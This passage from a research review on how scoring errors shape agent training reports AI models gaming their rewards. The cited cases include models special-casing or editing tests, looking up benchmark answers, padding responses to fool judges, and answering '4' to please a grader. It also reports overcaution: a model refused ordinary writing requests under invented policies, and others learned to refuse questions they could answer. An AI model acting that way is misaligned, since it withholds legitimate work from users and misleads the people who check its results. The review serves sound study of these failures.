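| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped GPT-5 mini most with office software, where its score on presentations rose from 45.1 to 76.3. It gained only 1.8 points on the database tasks. More reasoning helped less than more evidence, since the model scored lower with high reasoning effort than with medium. None of these scores is very high, given that a judge that accepts every attempt gets an F1 of 67 when half of the attempts are successes.

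### When a check is the answer key

Both VeriCUA papers measured their judges against the benchmarks' official checks, which were mostly programs written by people. If a judge correctly accepts work that the official check rejects, that counts as a false positive. The comparison can therefore show which judge agrees most often with the official checks, but not that any judge is more accurate than they are.

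On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of their system's 28 false positives were mistakes by the official check. If so, the official check rejected at least 10% of successful attempts, roughly in line with the human audits. Correcting those mistakes would lower the system's false-positive rate from 13.9% to around 5%. The other two scorers' rates would probably change as well, so the corrected figure isn't comparable with their uncorrected ones.

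The human-labelled studies don't settle the comparison either, because none of them tests hand-written checks, generated checks, judges that read a recording and judges that inspect the environment on the same attempts. Rosset and colleagues tested only judges. Gan and colleagues tested only hand-written checks, as did Dong and colleagues, and both used only attempts that those checks had marked as failures. The evidence supports inspecting an application before writing a check for it or judging work done in it. The evidence that an inspecting judge can replace a carefully tested check is weaker.

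Such a judge can already help find a check's mistakes. Among 814 recorded attempts, Sun and colleagues found 81 where VeriCUA's firm verdict contradicted the official label. A model from a different family then judged those 81 attempts without seeing either verdict. Its verdict matched VeriCUA's on 51 and the official label on 20, and it could not decide on the other 10.

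## What wrong verdicts do to the trained agent

Two scorers with the same error rate can have very different effects on an agent. Random errors mostly slow training. If the errors follow a pattern, the agent can learn the pattern, and a few wrong verdicts may make it fail at a whole class of tasks it used to do well.

### A model of random error

Suppose every successful attempt has the same chance of rejection, $e_+$, and every failed attempt has the same chance of acceptance, $e_-$. (These are the false negative rate $\beta$ and the false positive rate $\alpha$ of the last section, in the notation that papers on training use.) If $r^*$ is 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure, the average reward is

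$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = e_- + (1 - e_+ - e_-)\, r^*$$

A failure earns $e_-$ on average and a success earns $1 - e_+$. Solving for $r^*$ gives a corrected reward:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

With 5% false positives and 20% false negatives, the denominator is 0.75. An accepted attempt then gets a reward of 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.27, and a rejected one gets −0.05 / 0.75, or about −0.07. Rewards now average 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures, although the formula doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

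In GRPO, this correction has no effect. Write $D$ for $1 - e_+ - e_-$. Subtracting $e_-$ from every reward lowers the group's mean by the same amount, and dividing by $D$ changes the standard deviation by the same factor:

$$\frac{\hat{r} - \text{mean}(\hat{r})}{\text{std}(\hat{r})} = \frac{(r - \text{mean}(r))/D}{\text{std}(r)/D} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation keep a factor of $1/D$, which works like a higher learning rate. A correction would change which attempts the algorithm favours only if it used different error rates for different attempts in the same group.

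The correction also leaves the rewarded attempts as unreliable as before, which matters most on hard tasks. With the same error rates, 1,000 attempts would give these results:

| Real success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

On the hardest tasks, three in four rewards go to failed attempts. Removing every false negative would raise the share of rewards that go to successful attempts only from 25% to 29%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%. In about 29% of groups of eight attempts, none would succeed but at least one would be rewarded, so training on those groups would reinforce only failures.

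Training can still move in the right direction, because each success has an 80% chance of a reward and each failure only 5%. False positives partly cancel out over many groups if they fall on unrelated mistakes, because they reinforce each mistake only occasionally, but not if they keep falling on the same mistake.

### Correcting a vision judge

Sumyk and Kosovan tested the correction on computer-use agents, with Qwen2-VL-7B judging the final screenshot. They built 7,560 tasks, 60 for each of 42 applications on macOS, Windows and Linux. On a third of the tasks, they compared the judge's verdicts with the true outcomes to estimate its error rates for each operating system. On the rest, they trained an open agent called UI-TARS with PPO, using either the raw verdicts or the corrected rewards. They trained one agent for all three systems and also a separate agent for each. The table gives success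 rates on outside benchmarks:

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

For the separate agents, raw verdicts added 7.5 points on average and the correction added another 5.1. For the single agent, the correction added only 1.6.

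The derivation makes the 5.1 points hard to explain. PPO doesn't normalise rewards within a group, but on one operating system the correction shifts and scales every reward in the same way. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in expectation, such a change doesn't affect policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The correction therefore gave the agent no new information about which attempts had succeeded, but it did make the rewards larger, which can act like a higher learning rate.

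The single agent is different because the judge's error rates vary between operating systems. The correction gives more weight to the systems on which the judge is least reliable, which changes what the agent learns. Yet the correction helped this agent least. Larger updates or chance seem more likely to explain the separate agents' gains, especially as the published results give one success rate per setup and no spread across repeated runs. Training on raw verdicts at a higher learning rate would help show whether larger updates explain the gains.

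The error rates, which Sumyk and Kosovan measured beforehand, may also change as the agent improves.

### Why false positives do more damage

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, also trained UI-TARS on a vision judge's verdicts, and compared several ways of using the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They measured its precision (the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded) and its recall (the share of real successes it accepted) on labelled attempts. They then trained an agent with each version and tested it on OSWorld tasks in a browser, an email program and a video player:

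| What the judge uses | Precision | Recall | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's messages | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, with a vote | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The judge that recognised the most successes trained the weakest agent, and the judge that missed nearly half of them trained the best. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives hurt more than false negatives. They suggest that a reward steers the agent towards a specific way of acting, whereas a zero gives it little information about what to do instead. The differences are small, and the agent's messages may also have done harm by letting it earn rewards for claiming success. But an earlier paper on vision-language rewards, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), also found that false positives lowered the final score more than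 false negatives did.

For the vote, the system queries the judge four times and gives a reward only if the judge rules all four times that the task succeeded. If the four verdicts had been independent, recall would have fallen from 61.7% to about 14%. It fell only to 51.1%, so the judge usually repeated its verdict, right or wrong. Voting removes errors that vary between calls but not those the judge makes every time.

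The full method raised UI-TARS's success rate on OSWorld from 17.7% to 20.2%. In one stage, the agent practised on the benchmark's own tasks with only the judge's verdicts as rewards. Success on possible tasks rose by 4.5 points. But 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible, and the agent should recognise and decline them. The published averages imply that it did so about 90% of the time before training and about 70% after. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge may not know the software well enough to tell which tasks are impossible, or that its false positives may have made the agent overconfident.

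### How much random error training tolerates

The sum $e_+ + e_-$ appears again in a theory of GRPO by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. Let $p$ be the share of the model's attempts that are wrong and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. They show that on average

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{1 - e_+ - e_-}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything except $1 - e_+ - e_-$ is positive. If the two error rates add up to less than 1, the share of wrong attempts falls towards zero. If they add up to more than 1, the scorer rewards failures more often than successes and the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards.

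So in this theory, random errors affect how fast a model learns but not how good it finally becomes. For the hard task above, with 2% success, the formula gives initial progress about 43% as fast as with a perfect scorer. False negatives matter more near the end of training. Doubling the length of a long run cuts the remaining wrong attempts to a quarter if there are no false negatives, but only to a half if there are.

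Real training runs may be too short for a model trained with a noisy reward to catch up with one trained with an accurate reward. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested two small models on school mathematics, with artificial errors added to the reward. Using more computing for extra attempts per problem did not close the gap in accuracy.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report less harm from wrong verdicts. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, corrupted the test results in various ways, and evaluated the model with the true tests on 90 other problems. In the main experiment, they inverted every test result for some groups of attempts. Inverting 20% of groups lowered the model's score by less than 1 point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about 2, but inverting 40% lowered it substantially.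 The estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

This kind of error is unusually easy to tolerate. Inverting a whole group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens to a share $p$ of groups, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20%, the average update keeps 60% of its size and points in the same direction. A judge is more likely to misjudge some attempts in a group and not others, which changes their order. Plesner and colleagues compared several kinds of error, all at a rate of 10%, and two real judges that predicted the test results without running the code:

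| Source of the reward | Final score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.487 |
| Correct tests | 0.884 |
| 10% of groups inverted | 0.883 |
| One test inverted for the whole group | 0.881 |
| All tests inverted for one attempt | 0.863 |
| Single test results inverted | 0.852 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.652 |

Errors on separate attempts or single results lowered performance by 2 to 3 points, while errors shared by the whole group had almost no effect. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

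Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The agent trained with the smaller judge peaked early and then got worse while the judge's scores kept rising, perhaps because the agent had begun to exploit the judge's errors. This agrees with ZeroGUI's result, though the two judges differed in more than precision. The tests with artificial errors can't show which kind of error is worse, because with whole-group errors, swapping the two error rates leaves the advantages unchanged.

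Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, report that two corrections each beat uncorrected training in mathematics. The first uses the formula above. The second reweights the updates and needs only the false negative rate, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking answers that a rule rejected. However, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, as the algebra suggests.

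### What a gain proves

A model that improves when trained with a noisy reward may not have learned from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

One explanation is that GRPO caps how much a changed probability can count, which can favour what the model already tends to do even when rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs. This habit goes with better answers, and it rose from 65% of responses to over 90% during training. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from such rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggest another cause, that the model had already seen some test problems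 and training helped it recall them.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a related experiment in which the same model had improved even though every answer in its answer key was supposedly wrong. They found that about 16% of these answers were correct. With only wrong answers left, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than with a correct key, about the same as when the model was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. When half of the key was wrong, none of the improved algorithms they tried did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO. These included a correction by Cai and colleagues that assumes errors are random, but a wrong answer in the key skews the grading of every attempt at that question in the same way.

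Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of human mistakes in training tasks. They checked 600 tasks from BIRD, the collection of database questions, and corrected 372. Models trained on the original tasks were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. A programmatic check with a faulty answer key can therefore do considerable harm even when its code works correctly.

These results also limit what the computer-use experiments prove. If an agent improves after training on a judge's verdicts, the training procedure as a whole helped, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the verdicts. Sumyk and Kosovan's setups don't include an agent trained on random verdicts for comparison. ZeroGUI's comparison between versions of the judge is more informative, because only the judge changed.

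### Errors with a pattern

Egashira and colleagues studied errors that follow a pattern by adding them to a perfect check for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the check rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to use another and finished nearly as well as with the perfect check. Even a check that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector didn't classify as English.

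Patterned false positives had worse effects. When the check accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word to mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation code, made up its output, and ended up with almost no correct answers. The initial error rate did not predict the damage. A check that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though it accepted more wrong answers.

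Rejecting one format did little harm because the models could give the same answer in another. If a scorer rejects every answer on a subject, the model cannot earn full reward on that subject.

### Twelve answers about former states

Yue and Vance (2026) studied how wrong verdicts affect the trained agent in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earned more on average only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run used 750 training questions and 120 steps of GRPO, and the tests used different questions.

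Most runs used either an answer key or a judge that returned the probability that an answer was correct. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted many wrong answers, and the models learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance also tried stricter thresholds. In the strictest version, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

The training set included 17 questions about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia. Llama could already answer 12 of them correctly, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 0.96 probability of being correct, but the threshold was above 0.98. After training, Llama responded "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. It still answered nearly all questions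 about present-day capitals.

| Source of the reward | Known former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge, usual threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge, strict threshold | 98% | 82% |
| Answer key with random rejections added | 50% | 19% |
| The model's own vote | 11% | 9% |

The row with random rejections shows that strictness explains part of the loss, since those models refused questions about as often overall. To test whether the twelve verdicts explained the rest, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused 31% of the unseen capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. In a copy of a more lenient judge, which accepted as many answers as the key did,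 the same change raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

When Yue and Vance prevented Llama from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased the capitals. Llama also refused to give 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge that trained it would have accepted, depending on the judge.

A developer who watched only overall accuracy and the number of refusals would have missed this. The models trained by judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions and those trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6, but the refusals were concentrated in different places.

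A jury of five judges didn't help. Its majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models lost 85% and 95% of the category. The judges came from different developers but had the same weakness. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

Errors without a pattern affected the model's answers only on the questions where they occurred. One artificial scorer accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the model was trained with it, the scorer accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on training questions, which the model had memorised, but only about 35% on new ones. Training with a scorer that had the right answers also had little effect on new questions, adding only about one correct answer per hundred.

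An answer key can cause similar damage. On one of the three question sets, the key compared the text of each answer with a short reference answer and rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. These errors occurred across all kinds of question, and the models learned to refuse in general. Llama answered "I don't know" to 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs refused all of them.

### A model graded by its own vote

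Yue and Vance also trained models without a key or a judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model itself. If at least 20 were the same, that answer served as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Across six combinations of model and question set, training on the vote among a model's 32 sampled answers scored 0.2 points below training on the real answer key on a 100-point scale (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The vote worked because the models mainly learned when to trust their own answers, and the 32 samples already contained that information. It worked less well on one question set for Qwen, which often repeated the same wrong answer. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled questions to choose that number. Better-informed judges scored higher than the vote, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 2.0 points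 and a judge that could see the reference answer by 3.1.

### From trivia to agents

These were short factual questions, not agent tasks. The models used no tools and could not try again. Yue and Vance also applied a strong penalty for departing from the models' original behaviour. Without it, far more of the models' answers changed.

The reward for "I don't know" matters most for the comparison. Many agent tasks give no reward for stopping early, so if a faulty check rejects every attempt, the agent learns nothing, not even to refuse. The risk that it learns to refuse is greater when it can earn a reward by declining a task or handing it to a person. Suppose a shop's agent gets half the full reward for passing a request to staff, and the scorer wrongly rejects most refunds to gift cards. The agent could learn to send every gift-card refund to staff, including ones it knows how to handle.

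The numbers probably won't carry over to agents, and neither should the result for the model's own vote. Several correct attempts at an office task may leave different files or messages, so there may be no majority answer. On a task that the agent completes 2% of the time, the majority would usually be wrong. An agent can also discover methods by acting in its environment, so it could learn much more from correct verdicts than a model answering trivia from memory does.

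A model should still be able to turn a scorer's errors about a recognisable kind of task into a general rule, because it can tell the kind of task from the instructions. Yue and Vance recommend checking for such errors before training by scoring either answers that the untrained model gives consistently or a sample known to be correct, then counting the rejections for each kind of question. For the shop's agent, a developer could score known correct refunds to cards, bank accounts and gift cards separately, because a scorer that wrongly rejects 5% of refunds overall might be rejecting nearly all of those to gift cards.

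## Whether agents game programs or judges more

Most of the wrong verdicts in the last section arose without any effort from the agent. But training also reinforces any behaviour that exploits a scorer's errors, and agents have learned to game both programs and judges. None of the studies below trains the same agent extensively against both a carefully tested program and a strong judge, so they don't show whether agents game programs or judges more often. However, they show that the two differ in how easily developers can notice and fix the gaming, and in how well a trick transfers between tasks.

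### Cheating a program

An agent that writes code can cheat its tests by *special-casing*, which means writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without calculating them. It can also edit the tests or the scoring code. If the environment contains stored answers, the agent may find and read them.

In November 2025, the US standards agency NIST collected examples of models cheating on evaluations. METR had seen models change tests or scoring code, and find existing solutions, when it evaluated their skill at software and AI research. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the web, and the models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule and didn't understand that it was doing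 anything wrong.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more directly by making impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model can pass only by cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. All these examples come from tests of finished models. The models may have learned the tricks in training, but the tests don't show how they learned them.

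In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI tried to produce this kind of cheating from scratch. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker, some trivial to exploit and some difficult even for the best open models. Each problem's description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. A second, secure checker also scored every program, and the gap between the two rewards was used to estimate cheating.

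Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat surprisingly slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. In one run, the gap between the checkers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent cheats in that run were genuine attempts at a correct program, with bugs that the flawed checker missed.

Other models have learned much faster. Damani and colleagues' arithmetic model, which only had to edit a test file, cheated almost every time. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes built into four games, again without being told to. The difficulty of the trick probably explains some of the difference. An agent that must write intricate code to fool a checker gets no reward for partial progress, so training has nothing to reinforce until an attempt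 succeeds by chance.

### Cheating a judge

The trick that fools a judge may be only a form of words, which any language model can produce. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a rule compared the final answer with the correct one. In others, the judge Qwen2.5-1.5B read the problem, the correct answer and the model's response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. These are the models' accuracies on new problems:

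| Source of the reward | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Judge | 20.7% | 1.9% |

When the judge provided the reward, the smaller model's accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's score rose sharply. The model had learned to fill its responses with brackets and formatting tags that caused the judge to misgrade them. The larger model ended up almost unable to solve the problems. This happened even though the judge was shown the correct answers, but the judge was very weak, no bigger than the larger of the two models it was training.

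Stronger judges can fail in a less obvious way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers to general requests (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They used these judges to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' answers as a stand-in for true quality. The agreement figures below are for a fixed set of answers, and 100 means perfect agreement.

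| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned only from rewards | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

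Nearly all the trained models eventually got close to full marks from their own judges. The models still learned to exploit the judge that agreed best with gpt-oss-120b on the fixed answers, so high agreement before training is little protection against exploitation.

The answers behind the last two rows are worse than the results suggest. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that all used the same strategy. The model refused an ordinary request, invented a policy that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. For example, when a user asked for 350 words on the habits of successful people, it replied that it wasn't allowed to write text. Both its own judge and gpt-oss-120b rated such answers highly.

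The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of a benchmark called Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but it scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost as high as OpenAI's o3. It had learned to add new requirements to the user's request, which its own answer then met. The two other base models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so a weakness in the judge doesn't guarantee that every model will learn to exploit it.

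In these experiments, nobody chose the weakness that the model would exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* plants a known one, in a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores the answer against a rubric. A second looks for a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as a particular word, and returns $b = 1$ if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The reward is

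$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two sets of questions, one about health and one about following instructions. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell:

| Questions | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
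| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

Without a planted feature, training produced test scores of 47.4 on health and 33.3 on instructions. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers early in training, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Within each set of questions, the model found the feature sooner when the ratio was higher, perhaps because rewarding good answers also reinforced the features that came with them. Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage, leaving the model worse than before training. Because the researchers chose the bonus, CHERRL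 shows how hacking develops but not how often it would develop with an ordinary judge.

### Predicting the first loophole

A developer who finds ten weaknesses in a judge may want to know which of them the agent will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from a pattern's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses in which the model produces the pattern before training, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. The product is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern at the start of training.

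Suppose each step has 256 responses and a judge has three weaknesses (with invented numbers):

| Pattern | Model produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim of authority with no working | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| A meaningless symbol | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| A bare statement that the answer is correct | 4% | 5% | 0.5 |

The claim of authority earns the most rewards, so Lyu and colleagues' theory predicts that the model will exploit it first, even though the judge accepts the symbol more often and the model writes the bare statement more often. In their main runs, the first pattern the model exploited had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before its use rose sharply. At 3.1 rewards per step, a pattern would earn 300 in about 100 steps, or fewer if it becomes more common along the way.

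They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with seven judges. Of 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation, and the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest FPR in only 6 and was the model's most frequent pattern in 2. FPR alone still separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones quite well. Across the runs with the four main judges, it ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

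A more accurate judge was sometimes exploited more often. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while its predecessor, which was 93.3% accurate, was exploited in one. The more accurate judge accepted empty answers more often, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this weakness because the untrained model hardly ever produced empty answers.

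Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of responses to these problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. GRPO gives an accepted response an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the acceptance rate, or +2.0 on a hard problem and +0.75 on an easy one. Training therefore reinforces a successful trick much more strongly on hard problems.

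Lyu and colleagues had to add the 14 patterns to the model's fine-tuning data to produce any hacking, because only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses contained any of them. The patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six later runs, they added only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure again predicted which one the model exploited first in every run. All these results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, 300 steps of training and short mathematical answers. The method also can't predict a trick that nobody has thought to look for.

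Exposure should apply to programs too, although Lyu and colleagues tested only judges. A deterministic checker always accepts or always rejects the same cheat, so its false positive rate on a given task is 1 or 0, and the prediction depends on how often the agent tries the cheat. That fits EleutherAI's difficulty in getting small models to cheat. Stronger agents can write more of the code that cheating requires, which gives developers a reason not to rely on results from small models for them.

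### Why the real task matters

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) calls hacking "a dynamics problem". On this view, a flaw in the reward is only part of the explanation, because how quickly an agent exploits it also depends on what else the agent could learn. Prime Intellect trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write short texts under rules that a program could check, and secretly rewarded the word "silver":

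$$r = (1-h)\,V + h\,H$$

$V$ is the score for following the rules, $H$ is 1 if the text contains the word, and $h$ is the word's weight. The request and the hidden bonus stayed the same while the difficulty of earning $V$ changed:

| How the model earned the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
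| Follow the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Follow any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The model learned to use the word fastest when it could not improve at the real task, because the task was either too hard or already mastered. Prime Intellect's explanation is that rewards within a group then differ mainly by whether the text contains the word, so the model has little else to learn from. The company gives one figure per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

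This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that models did not cheat on easy problems. But in their experiment, a trick earned the same reward as a correct answer, so a model that could solve a problem gained nothing by cheating. Prime Intellect's bonus is added to the reward for the task, so a model can still gain from it after mastering the task. Rubrics typically add points in the same way, which suggests that an agent could keep learning to flatter a judge on work it already does well. With a pass-or-fail check, the incentive to cheat should be greatest on tasks that the agent can't do.

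Prime Intellect also found that models can learn rare tricks, though more slowly. In a separate experiment, it rewarded a model for using other words in a story about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, but after 100 steps it was in 47.7% of stories and still rising. With 128 stories per step, the initial exposure for "Tuesday" was only about 0.2, far below the 1.9 at which Lyu and colleagues' models began to exploit patterns. That threshold is therefore specific to their training setup, which used a much lower learning rate.

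### Learning to seek reward

A model can cheat from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader rewards. In *reward seeking*, which is more general, the model forms a belief about what the grader rewards and acts on it, even if that means doing something its user or developer doesn't want. In one evaluation, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

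That example comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model may distrust a claim about its grader that appears in a prompt, so they put the belief into the model by training it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy of the model learned that graders reward a certain coding style while its developers prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

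$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the style, $G_f$ means that the grader prefers it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developers prefer the alternative. If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero.

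The opposing authority is there to rule out an innocent explanation. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), points out that a model that learns only about the grader's preference may assume that users share it and follow it to please them.

Højmark and colleagues measured several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on the grader's apparent preferences, for instance when it had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete a task. To check the method, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points,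 compared with 33 for the original model.

The study didn't compare programs with judges, so it doesn't show which encourages reward seeking more. A replication suggests that programmatic rewards don't always produce it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after training on verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. The training runs in the two studies may have differed in length, variety of tasks or many other ways.

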